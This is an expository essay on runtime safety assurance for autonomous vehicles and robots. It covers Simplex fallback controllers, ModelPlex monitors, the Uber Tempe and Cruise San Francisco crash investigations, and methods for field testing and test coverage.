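Assuming the worst road conditions makes the car safe but hardly usable. A complex controller that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and stops 2 metres behind a queue of traffic would start braking 58 metres from the queue. Under the assumption in the last row, the fallback would take over at 64 metres, before the complex controller had started to brake. The car would then make an emergency stop at every queue, even though the complex controller was driving correctly.

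The system also has to return control to the complex controller eventually. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. If the same distance triggered both switches, a car near the threshold could switch back and forth several times a second, so it makes sense to require a larger distance for returning control.

Other methods restrain a complex controller by correcting its commands slightly or blending them with those of a safe controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) considers Simplex a better fit for machines with little computing power. According to the paper, filters that correct commands can chatter, blended control is hard to certify, and computing every state the system could reach takes too long.

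The hardest part of Simplex is usually proving that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

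### Checking that the proof still applies

The braking rule is provably safe in a model where the brakes respond within half a second and slow the car by at least 6 metres per second squared. On a slippery road the car may slow less than this, and the proof, though still correct, no longer applies to it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that checks during operation whether the real system still behaves like the model in the proof.

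The formula to be proved has the form φ → [α*]ψ. Here α models one control cycle, in which the controller makes a choice and the physical system responds, and the star means that the cycle repeats any number of times. The formula means that if the system starts in a state where φ holds, then ψ holds after every possible run.

Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank that must never hold more than m litres. A controller reads the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. In the model, f may be at most (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next reading. With 98 litres in a 100-litre tank and readings at most 4 seconds apart, the limit is 0.5 litres per second.

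A monitor for the safety condition itself, x ≤ m, would be useless here, because it would raise an alarm only once the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex instead derives three monitors from the model:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. A command of 0.6 litres per second exceeds the limit, so the monitor replaces it with a safe default, such as closing the valve.
- The *model monitor* compares successive readings. After 4 seconds at 0.25 litres per second, the tank should hold 99 litres. If it holds 99.6, the valve may be faulty, and the proof no longer applies.
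- The *prediction monitor* allows for a limited error in the model. Suppose the real flow can exceed the command by up to 0.2 litres per second. A command of 0.4 passes the controller monitor, but the tank could then reach 98 + 4 × 0.6 = 100.4 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects it.

The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. For example, if a car slows from 15 to only 14.7 metres per second in its first tenth of a second of braking, the road is providing a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared instead of 6. The model monitor can detect this, but if the car switched to braking with 26 metres left, it can no longer stop in time.

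Computer algebra handles the difficult computation in advance, so the monitors only evaluate arithmetic formulas during operation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, explains that if the proof's assumptions hold in one state and the monitor confirms that the model allows the step to the next state, then the next state is safe too.

The method still needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model because, as Mitsch and Platzer note, no controller can guarantee safety if the deviation is unlimited. Engineers have to choose this limit, much as they had to choose the size of the distribution shift for conformal prediction. If the limit is too small, the guarantee may be false, and if it is too large, the fallback takes over too often.

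### A test on Autoware

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system among the designs that researchers have verified with KeYmaera X, a program for proofs of this kind. Self-driving software is harder to verify because there is so much of it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the approach to one part of Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. This part receives a planned path, given as a series of points with target speeds, and computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

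Ishii first used KeYmaera X to prove that, in a simplified model, the car stays within a narrow band around the arc to its next target point and has the right speed if it gets there. Ishii also proved that some sequence of commands will bring the car to the target from any state it can reach. Ishii then instrumented Autoware and ran 163 trips on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in both a simple simulator and AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. A script divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending at a target point, and checked whether every step met the conditions of the proof.

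In these results, "reaching the target" means passing within 0.2 metres of it at a speed within 0.8 metres per second of the planned speed.

| Result of the stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
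| Did not fit the model at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row is the most important. At every tolerance Ishii tried, the car reached its target whenever the monitor found no violation. False alarms were fairly rare. The car still reached the target in about one in six of the stretches that broke a condition in the simple simulator, and in about one in ten in AWSIM.

About a tenth of the stretches started outside the model, so the proof did not apply to them. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share that met all conditions and reached the target fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. These percentages exclude a few trips (7 and 19) that produced no recordings because planning or control failed.

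Ishii injected no faults and checked the recordings afterwards, so no fallback ever took over. The script is fast enough to run during a drive, but that does not show how well a car would recover after an alarm. The proof also does not rule out collisions, because a car can stay within 20 centimetres of its planned path and still hit a pedestrian standing on it.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

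A fallback can also protect the car but leave it unable to do its job. Tsai and Hariri simulated cars that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal before their fuel ran out. They injected faults into the high-level commands, such as an order to skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a wasteful route. These faults need not cause a collision, so a monitor that checks only for unsafe driving does not detect them.

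Their own monitor simulates each command several steps ahead. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. They tested each method on the same 108 faulty missions.

| Method | Missions completed | Missions in which it detected the problem | Average fallback activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
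| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor had no rules about missions, so its result doesn't show a weakness in the architecture. The monitor in the third row did have mission rules and often detected the problem, but usually too late to save the mission. It therefore activated the fallback 30 times per run, and the system completed no more missions than it did without a monitor.

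Predicting further ahead raised the share of missions that the new monitor completed from 52% with one step to 72% with four, but eight steps brought it only to 73%. On trips without faults, the share of good commands that the monitor rejected rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The fall may be chance, because the completion rates for these trips (67%, 83% and 100%) suggest that there were only about six per setting.

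Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite their monitor. The fallback had taken over in all 30. In 24, the car got into an unsafe driving situation, often in dense traffic. Detection was late or absent in only 9. A better monitor would therefore have saved some of these missions, but most needed a better fallback. The researchers used a simple highway simulator with three checkpoint layouts and placed the faults where they would do the most harm, so the percentages are weak evidence about real roads.

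### Why stopping is not always safe

The braking calculation treats a stationary car as safe. A stopped car won't drive into the obstacle ahead, but a truck behind could still hit it. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled 1,194 driving systems in 2024 because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which increased the risk of a crash. A car can also stop on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire engine.

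Engineers call the state that a self-driving car should reach after a failure a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the car only has to reach a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Where the car should stop, and whether it should move first, depends on what is around it. Two well-documented crashes show what can happen when the car's software makes the wrong choice.

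### Tempe, 2018: a delay before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the software's record of the last seconds before the collision.

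| Seconds before impact | What the software detected | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
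| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

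Once the software identified the danger, a rule called action suppression held back the brakes for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

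The switching calculation shows how late the software responded. Within Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph (20 metres per second) needs about 42 metres to stop. It covers 26 metres while the braking builds up and 16 at full strength. To stop in time, the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still 74 metres away, and the software had already been detecting something for 1.7 seconds. But the software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then waited another second. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

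In Simplex terms, the operator was the fallback, and Uber assumed she would be watching. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and had glanced that way 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor handling of risk as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation, so an operator is a poor fallback unless something checks that they are alert.

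Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. After the crash, Uber made these available again. It also changed its software to keep an object's movement history when the object's classification changed, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

### San Francisco, 2023: moving after a collision

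On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Koopman used two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi detected something in the road and began to brake, but it struck her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again towards the kerb with the woman underneath.

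The fallback worked as designed, but it relied on a wrong description of the crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software selected either staying put or pulling over based on the type of collision, including where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and selected pulling over. Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* that the software also had the wrong position for the car, which was already in the lane next to the kerb.

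The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. A different monitor finally stopped the car. Her body was holding one wheel back, the wheel spun, and the software registered a fault in the car's motion. Without that, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

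Cruise had assumed that the software would identify what the car had hit. The software is least likely to do so just after a collision, when a person may be too close to the car for its sensors to detect. A safer rule would be for the car to stay stopped whenever a pedestrian was nearby before the impact and the software can no longer locate them. Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems and reported that the car would have remained stationary with its updated collision software. When it filed the recall, Cruise had installed the update only in its supervised test fleet and planned to update the driverless cars before they returned to the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which notes that Cruise had since gone out of business.

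One car failed to act, and the other acted when it should have waited. In both cases, the choice of response relied on the perception software that had just misinterpreted the scene. Proving that a fallback brakes or pulls over correctly does not prevent a perception error from leading to the wrong response. The wheel-slip monitor was useful because its measurement did not depend on recognizing a person.

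### Asking a person for help

A robotaxi without an operator on board can request help from a remote one. Cruise had contractors in Arizona for this, though nobody watched each car continuously. Koopman's timeline shows that they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in five seconds, so remote staff cannot replace emergency braking. They could have helped after the car had stopped, and Koopman argues that it should not have moved again without their permission.

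Waiting for permission works only if somebody is free to give it. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which needs two minutes of help once every five hours. That makes 200 requests an hour, enough work for about seven people, so a staff of ten has spare capacity. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights in one district and 300 cars ask for help at once, the ten need an hour to deal with them, even if no other car asks for anything, and the average car waits 29 minutes for its turn.

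The calculation for normal days treats requests as independent, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects many cars at once. Waiting cars may also block one another and the streets other cars need, which leads to more requests. Hiring enough staff for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. A company can reduce the peak by letting cars treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign without asking, or by keeping cars out of the affected district, though those already there still need somewhere safe to wait.

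## Running tests in the field

A test can recreate a dangerous situation, whereas a runtime monitor can only check one that arises during operation. A single failed manoeuvre can lead to field tests offline, on a separate copy of the system, and online, on the operational system. It can also lead to in-house tests with data collected in the field, which Bertolino and colleagues call *ex-vivo testing*.

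### A lane change in front of a van

In a hypothetical near miss, a robotaxi is driving at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) towards a lane closure. It moves into the next lane 16 metres in front of a van travelling at 16 metres per second. The van's driver takes a second to react, then brakes hard and avoids a collision. A bus had hidden the van until just before the lane change, and the robotaxi's software estimated the van's speed at only 10 metres per second.

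Let g be the gap, u the speed at which the van is closing it, and r the driver's reaction time. The gap shrinks by u·r before the van starts to brake. To avoid a collision, the van then has to slow down at a rate of at least

a = u² / (2(g − u·r))

In the near miss, the required braking is 8² / (2 × (16 − 8)), or 4 metres per second squared. Suppose the company forbids lane changes that force anyone to brake at more than 2. The manoeuvre broke this rule, but the software's own check approved it because it used the wrong speed for the van and so got only 0.14.

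| | Ex-vivo | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The recording of the near miss, and altered versions of it | Live sensor data, sometimes with invented objects added | Real traffic, or a van driven by a tester |
| Software that runs | A copy in the laboratory | A second copy in the car, with no control over it | The software that drives the car |
| Trigger | A failure report or a new software version | A chosen situation, such as a fast vehicle approaching from behind | A tester's instruction or a change to the system |
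| Test oracle | The braking rule, using the van's true speed | The braking rule, or a comparison of several outputs | The van's measured braking and the safety driver's judgement |
| Main risk | The recording no longer fits once the software acts differently | The test disturbs the software that is driving | A crash |

In this example, a failure prompts the tests, which is unusual in research. Of the 72 studies whose test strategy Bertolino and colleagues could classify, 63 use tests only to anticipate failures, 5 only to respond to them, and 4 for both.

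### Ex-vivo: replaying the recording

Engineers feed the recorded sensor data into a copy of the software and check whether it makes the same mistake. They can then vary the recording, for example by making the van faster or keeping it behind the bus for longer. Neves and colleagues, whose work appears in the survey by Bertolino and colleagues, altered sensor data from autonomous vehicles in this way to cover more situations. Engineers can also add the near miss to the tests that every later version of the software must pass.

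The oracle can use data recorded after the decision, which the car's own software did not have at the time. The van was in full view a second later, so engineers can use the later images to work out how fast it was going when the robotaxi moved over.

A recording doesn't change when the corrected software acts differently. If the software now stays in its lane, the next recorded image still shows the road from the other lane. The recording can therefore test the first decision, but a simulator has to supply everything after that, including the van driver's behaviour. The result depends heavily on what the simulator's builders assume. If they assume the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react instead of one, the braking the van needs rises from 4 to 8 metres per second squared, which is about the limit for a car on a dry road.

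A replay can also fail to reproduce the fault. If the software misjudged the van because a message arrived late, but the recording omits arrival times, the copy in the laboratory may work correctly.

### Offline: a second copy in the car

An offline test could run the corrected software in the robotaxi alongside the current version. Both receive the same live sensor data, but only the current version can steer and brake. Whenever a fast vehicle approaches from behind in the next lane, the test records what the corrected version would have done. Engineers can also add an invented lane closure to the corrected version's input instead of waiting for roadworks.

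Running a new planner alongside the operational one exposes it to real glare, dirty lenses and sensor delays, which a simulator may leave out. But like a slow monitor, the new planner can make the operational one miss its deadlines, because it needs just as much computing time. It therefore needs its own processor, or it has to run less often and miss some of the situations in which it was meant to be tested.

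A test oracle, which judges whether the software behaved correctly, is harder to provide in the field than in the laboratory. A program in the car can wait a few seconds for a better estimate of a van's speed and then apply a rule for whether the car should have braked. Many other decisions have no such rule. One solution is to compare the software's outputs with each other.

### Metamorphic relations

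A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how a program's outputs should be related when its inputs are related in a known way. Testers can use it to find errors without knowing the correct output for any single input. For example, if a program calculates the length of a route, reversing a route of two-way streets should not change the length.

For the lane change, let f(g) be the software's decision when the van is g metres behind. If everything else stays the same, a larger gap cannot make the manoeuvre more dangerous, so

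if f(g) = "move", then f(g + d) = "move" for every d > 0

The real gap is 16 metres, and a test could run the second copy on inputs altered to show gaps of 20, 25 and 30 metres. Suppose the software moves over at 16, 20 and 30 metres but waits at 25. The decisions at 20 and 25 metres contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, although the test can't show which.

Software that moves over in all four cases satisfies the relation and still causes the near miss. Software that never changes lanes also satisfies it. A metamorphic relation can therefore reveal an inconsistency, but satisfying it is weak evidence that the decisions are right. Engineers also have to make sure that the relation is true. It assumes that everything except the van's position stays the same, which is not the case if moving the van back 10 metres puts it in a space occupied by a motorcycle.

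Murphy and colleagues brought this technique into the production environment. According to Bertolino and colleagues, the method captures a real execution of either one function or the whole program and uses it to generate further inputs. A copy of the program runs on these inputs in a sandbox, where it cannot affect the original, and the method checks whether the outputs are related as expected.

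### Testing when the program reaches a new state

Murphy and colleagues also developed a form of in-vivo testing (testing in the production environment) that starts from whatever state a program has reached in use. Developers build tests into the program's components. During normal operation, the program occasionally copies its own running process, including the values in memory, and runs a test in the copy while the original keeps running.

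This matters because some faults appear only in states that nobody would think to set up in a laboratory. In the robotaxi, the copy would start with the incomplete track of a van that has just emerged from behind a bus, and whatever else the software had stored after hours of driving.

An early version of the method picked tests at random, so it could test the same state repeatedly. A later version checks the values of the variables that a function uses and runs a test only if that state is new.

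This works less well for a car, because a gap of 16.01 metres is a different state from a gap of 16.00. Engineers would have to group the values into ranges. With 20 ranges for the gap, 10 for the closing speed and a yes or no for the lane closure, there are 400 states. Adding rain, darkness and five types of vehicle gives 8,000. If the ranges are too narrow, almost every moment counts as new and the tests use up the computer's time. With ranges that are too wide, a harmless lane change can mark a state as tested, and a dangerous one that falls into the same state moments later then goes untested.

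### Online: the car performs the manoeuvre

The third option is to have the operational car approach a lane closure while a tester drives a van up behind it. This test includes what the other two leave out, such as how quickly the steering responds and how the van's driver reacts, but it is the only one of the three that can cause a crash.

Testers can start with a large gap and reduce it. The table shows how hard the van must brake if the robotaxi moves over, given the speeds from the near miss and a one-second reaction time.

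| Gap | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 1 m/s² |
| 24 m | 2 m/s² |
| 16 m | 4 m/s² |
| 12 m | 8 m/s² |

Shortening the gap by the first 16 metres adds only 1 metre per second squared of braking, but shortening it from 16 to 12 metres doubles the braking to about the limit on a dry road. A sensible team would stop field tests well before that point and test the smallest gaps in the laboratory.

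A staged test can also make the manoeuvre look safer than it is, because the tester in the van expects the robotaxi to pull out. The tester might react in half a second, and at the original gap the van would then need to brake at only 2.7 metres per second squared.

Online tests can interfere with the system's internal messages instead of the traffic. Bertolino and colleagues describe a tool by Alnawasreh and colleagues that randomly delays messages between an embedded system's components and inserts invalid ones. On a moving car, such a test would need a separate safeguard. Caldas and colleagues give the example of Kobuki, a small mobile robot. A separate safety program stops the robot if it nears a drop, its bumper touches something or a wheel leaves the ground.

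### Keeping a test from affecting the real system

*Isolation* means preventing a field test from interfering with normal operation. The studies surveyed by Bertolino and colleagues mainly use copies, test modes and blocking, and some use methods that can undo a test's effects afterwards.

Cloning, the most popular method, runs the test on a copy of the program or of its current state. This protects the original's memory, but the copy can still affect the outside world. For example, if a test triggers a cloned planner's call for human help, the planner could send a real request to the remote operators.

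A test mode replaces risky connections with harmless substitutes. For example, a car's brake command goes to a small program that only records it. Test mode is dangerous if a component is still in it when the car has to brake. Developers also have to build the mode into each component from the start.

Blocking suspends the components that a test might disturb until the test has finished. This is acceptable for a robotaxi parked at a depot, but if the planner is suspended for half a second while the robotaxi is driving at 8 metres per second, it travels 4 metres without a plan.

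Rollback lets a test change the program's state and then restores the earlier state. Bobba and colleagues did this with transactional memory, which keeps a series of changes provisional until the program confirms them. The test runs as one of these series, and the system then discards its changes.

In some tests, the data is instead marked so that other programs can tell it from real data. An invented lane closure needs such a mark because the robotaxi might otherwise report it to the rest of the fleet and send other cars on a detour.

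None of these methods can undo a physical lane change. Once the robotaxi has moved over, the van has slowed down and the car behind it may have braked. Restoring the robotaxi's memory doesn't reverse these events, because the memory contains at most a description of them. Steering back is a new manoeuvre towards the closed lane, and the robotaxi might hit a car that has moved up in the meantime. Caldas and colleagues make the more general point that a robot's software and its physical surroundings constantly affect each other, so nobody can assess either in isolation. They suggest connecting the real software to a simulated environment, which again raises the problem of how realistic the simulation is.

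Lee and Sha used the Simplex architecture to limit the damage a faulty upgrade could do during testing. The original and upgraded components run side by side, and the system switches back to the original if the upgrade malfunctions. Switching back doesn't undo what the upgrade has already done, so it helps only if the original can still bring the system to safety.

### Shadow mode

*Shadow mode* means running driving software on live sensor data without letting it control the vehicle. It is a form of offline field testing, and it avoids the rollback problem because the software under test never moves the car.

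A similar method exists for ordinary software. Bertolino and colleagues report that Goh and colleagues ran a replica of a program on the live program's state and inputs, and that operators replaced the original once the replica had passed its tests. This works well if the replica's actions would have little effect on the inputs. A car's actions do affect its inputs, since its sensors record a different scene after it changes lanes.

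Engineers can use shadow mode to answer questions that don't depend on the car's next action, such as whether new perception software detects the van sooner, how accurately it estimates the van's speed, and whether it runs fast enough on the car's own computer. They can also find moments when the new and old software produce different outputs, and use recordings of these for ex-vivo tests. If both versions underestimate the van's speed by the same amount, however, this comparison won't reveal the error.

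Shadow mode cannot show how other people would have reacted to an action the car never took. Suppose the operational software waits behind the closure while the shadow software would have moved over. The recording shows the van driving past at a steady speed. If engineers place the imaginary robotaxi in its path, the van closes the 16-metre gap in two seconds and hits it. A real driver would probably have braked, perhaps in time, but engineers cannot tell from the recording because the driver had nothing to react to. Counting every such overlap as a crash overstates the danger of the shadow software, while assuming that everyone brakes in time understates it.

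The same problem arises if the operational software moves over when the shadow software would have waited. The recording cannot show whether the van's driver would have slowed to let the robotaxi in, or whether a car behind the robotaxi would have hit it as it stopped.

Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose the new software steers 10 centimetres too far to the left every second. If it were in control and did not correct itself, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. In shadow mode, the operational software keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the new software starts from there each second and its error never appears to exceed 10 centimetres.

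Engineers can learn how the software handles the consequences of its own actions only by using a simulator with assumed reactions or by letting the software drive. The amount of driving they need is a separate statistical question.

### Research on field testing up to 2017

Bertolino and colleagues began their survey by searching the Scopus database for phrases such as "runtime testing" and "in-vivo testing", which returned 1,238 items. They removed material from other subjects and items such as editorials, leaving 434. They kept 48 of these, after reading 66 doubtful cases in full, and added 31 by following references and citations. They excluded studies of runtime verification.

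Of the resulting 79 studies, 59 (75%) dealt with remote applications, which run on servers, and only 10 (13%) dealt with embedded software, which controls machines. Servers are easier to test in the field because they usually have spare computing power and engineers can copy their components. The work on embedded software concentrated on ex-vivo testing, which can be done safely in-house. Most of the evidence that field testing works therefore comes from software that doesn't control vehicles or other machines.

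Two studies (3%) tested systems of systems, in which independent systems cooperate. For example, a robotaxi might rely on a city's data feed for road closures and on a remote control centre for help. Each system might pass its own tests, but the combination could still fail, for instance if the city's feed and the car's map use different names for a closed street.

The findings on oracles are also discouraging. Of the 79 studies, 33 presented no specific oracle. Of the 46 that had one, 35 relied on knowledge of the particular application, 5 used general signs of trouble such as a crash or slow response, and 6 supported both. Only 20 of the 46 explained how their oracle worked. Bertolino and colleagues see the preference for application-specific oracles as a sign that many failures in the field do not crash the program. The near miss with the van was such a failure, because the software kept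 running and met its deadlines, and there was no collision.

Only 8 studies addressed privacy or security, although field data can contain sensitive information, and few measured how much isolation slows a system down. Companies may have solved some of these problems without publishing their work.

### Tests that adapt

A test written before release can become wrong when the system or its surroundings change. If a city lowers a speed limit from 50 to 40 km/h, a test that requires a robotaxi to drive at 50 will fail a car that obeys the law. *Self-adaptive field testing* is meant to solve this with tests that adjust themselves during operation.

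Silva, Bertolino and Pelliccione (2022), in *Self-adaptive Testing in the Field*, found 16 studies of self-adaptive field testing and described the area as "still in its infancy". An extended 2024 review with the same title covers 19 studies from 2012 to 2022, eight of them published after 2017. One method adjusts the tests of a smart vacuum cleaner as conditions change, using functions that score how well each test still fits. Another watches for phone settings that nobody has tested with an app, then runs tests in a separate user profile on the phone.

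The adaptation is still limited. Every method in the extended review uses decision rules fixed in the code, so developers must foresee what kinds of adjustment will be necessary. Only one method adapts the oracle, and none adapts the monitor. None of the 19 studies used metamorphic relations as oracles, though one team planned to. About half of the methods need a person, for example to start the tests or interpret the results.

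If an adaptive oracle learns what is normal from the robotaxi's own behaviour, and the robotaxi often changes lanes 16 metres in front of faster traffic, the oracle may stop flagging this as unsafe. The rule about how hard other drivers have to brake should therefore stay fixed, while details such as the local speed limit can change.

The extended review lists uncertainty, overhead, human involvement and isolation as the main challenges. It gives possible solutions for all of these except uncertainty, the problem that a system may meet conditions nobody predicted, which was the main reason for testing in the field.

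Field tests of robots also remain fairly improvised. Stadler, Biffl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Field-Testing and Monitoring for Safe and Secure Robotic Applications*, point out that they often depend on human observers, who can overlook critical problems. Their proposed framework, SMURF, would guide testers through a structured test while monitors adapt to collect the data needed to diagnose errors afterwards. In the lane-change test, for example, such a system could record every estimate of the van's speed during the manoeuvre and much less during the drive to the test site. The design extends earlier work on drone testing to robots that use ROS. The four-page paper presents only initial concepts, so it is too early to say whether SMURF would find more failures than a careful observer.

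### Guidelines for robots

Caldas and colleagues looked for practical advice on field testing and runtime verification for ROS robots. They found 27 relevant papers in three databases, including 16 that reported on runtime verification and only 9 on field testing. They also downloaded 1,088 public code repositories and searched them for working examples. They used this material to write 20 guidelines, 8 for developers and 12 for quality assurance teams.

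Some of the advice concerns design, such as giving each ROS node a single responsibility so that testers can isolate it more easily. Other guidelines cover the tests themselves, such as recording exploratory field tests so that engineers can replay them. Teams can use exploratory tests to find unusual cases and then repeat them in endurance tests.

The researchers asked developers and quality assurance staff whether each guideline was useful, clear and applicable to systems they had worked on, and received 55 answers. Most respondents agreed on most points, but for three guidelines the answers on applicability were too divided to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Ten respondents who had disagreed with some of these guidelines explained why.

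| Guideline | p-value for applicability | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Identify security and privacy constraints | 0.19 | Academic robots hold little sensitive data, and a team can simply keep a robot off the internet |
| Automate the creation and selection of tests and oracles | 0.34 | Too much work for a small project, and too much computing for complex scenarios |
| Create models of the robot and its surroundings | 0.10 | Too much work, and detailed models can be too slow |

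These results don't show that the three guidelines are inapplicable, and the first objection would not hold for a robotaxi that films the public and communicates with a control centre. The third objection is more serious. One expert working on a system to find cracks in tunnels reported that a detailed model would run at less than 0.3 times real speed even on a very good computer. At that speed, simulating an hour of operation would take more than three hours and twenty minutes, so the model couldn't keep up with a real robot.

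The respondents' general approval is only modest evidence that the guidelines work. The researchers sent 1,032 emails and also advertised the questionnaire publicly, so the 55 people who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most. Many of the addresses came from the papers and repositories behind the guidelines, so some respondents may have been judging advice based on their own work. The study also did not measure whether following the guidelines helps testers find more faults.

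Practitioners objected more sharply to fault injection, deliberately causing errors such as lost messages or noisy sensor readings to see how the robot responds. One wrote that developers would put a lot of work into fake faults and were "still going to miss so many real faults". Another warned that certification bodies would never approve code for injecting faults in a safety system. That objection is strongest for code that remains in the released product. A team can partly avoid this problem by injecting faults from a separate program on a test vehicle, but then the tested system differs slightly from the one customers use.

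Respondents generally considered the guidelines on writing precise specifications useful but were less sure that they could apply them to their own projects. One said that such advanced work was for "senior developers, not QA". If so, a company can't just give its testers a monitoring tool and expect them to write good rules. The developer who knows how the lane-change software works may have to write the braking rule, but if that developer misunderstood the requirement, they could make the same mistake in both the software and the rule.

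Caldas and colleagues also compared their guidelines with open problems from earlier surveys. They had no guideline for monitoring spread over several computers, or for monitors that do more than report a violation, for example by returning a ROS node to an earlier state. They also had no specific advice on adapting tests and oracles to unforeseen conditions, or on deciding who may run which field tests and when. They tried to write a guideline on contracts, in which each component states what it requires and what it guarantees, but found too few practical examples in industry.

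The guidelines suggest only ways to reduce imprecision in traces, such as synchronized clocks and reliable recording tools. One respondent had seen clocks occasionally make large jumps when they synchronized over a network. A timing error of a tenth of a second would misplace the van by 1.6 metres, enough to alter the verdict on a lane change close to the limit.

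## Test coverage compared with checks in the field

Field tests are slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers try to find as many faults as they can before a car leaves the laboratory. Many use a coverage criterion, usually expressed as a percentage, to decide what to test next and when to stop. Even for a six-line program, tests can reach 100% coverage and still miss a dangerous fault.

### A braking function that passes its tests

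The function below decides whether a car should brake for a stationary object ahead. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, and the brakes can decelerate the car at 6 metres per second squared.

```
function command(in_lane, gap, speed):
    needed = speed² / (2 × 6)
    result = "continue"
    if in_lane and gap < needed:
        result = "brake"
    return result
```

The programmer has forgotten that the brakes take half a second to act. At 15 metres per second the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking calculation, but the function uses 18.75.

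*Statement coverage* is the share of the program's executable statements that the tests run. *Branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that occur, so full coverage requires the "if" to come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that changing each condition in a decision, here "in_lane" and "gap < needed", can change the outcome on its own.

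Four tests at 15 metres per second satisfy all of these criteria:

| Test | Object in lane? | Gap | Correct command | Function's command | Coverage completed by this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 m | Brake | Brake | Statement |
| 2 | Yes | 50 m | Continue | Continue | Branch |
| 3 | No | 10 m | Continue | Continue | MC/DC |
| 4 | No | 50 m | Continue | Continue | Every combination of the two conditions |

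The function passes every test, but if an object is 22 metres ahead, it returns "continue" when the car should already be braking. A car that waits until the gap is 18.75 metres hits the object at 34 km/h. Any test at this speed with a gap between 18.75 and 26.25 metres would expose the fault, but none of the criteria requires one, because the code doesn't include the half-second delay.

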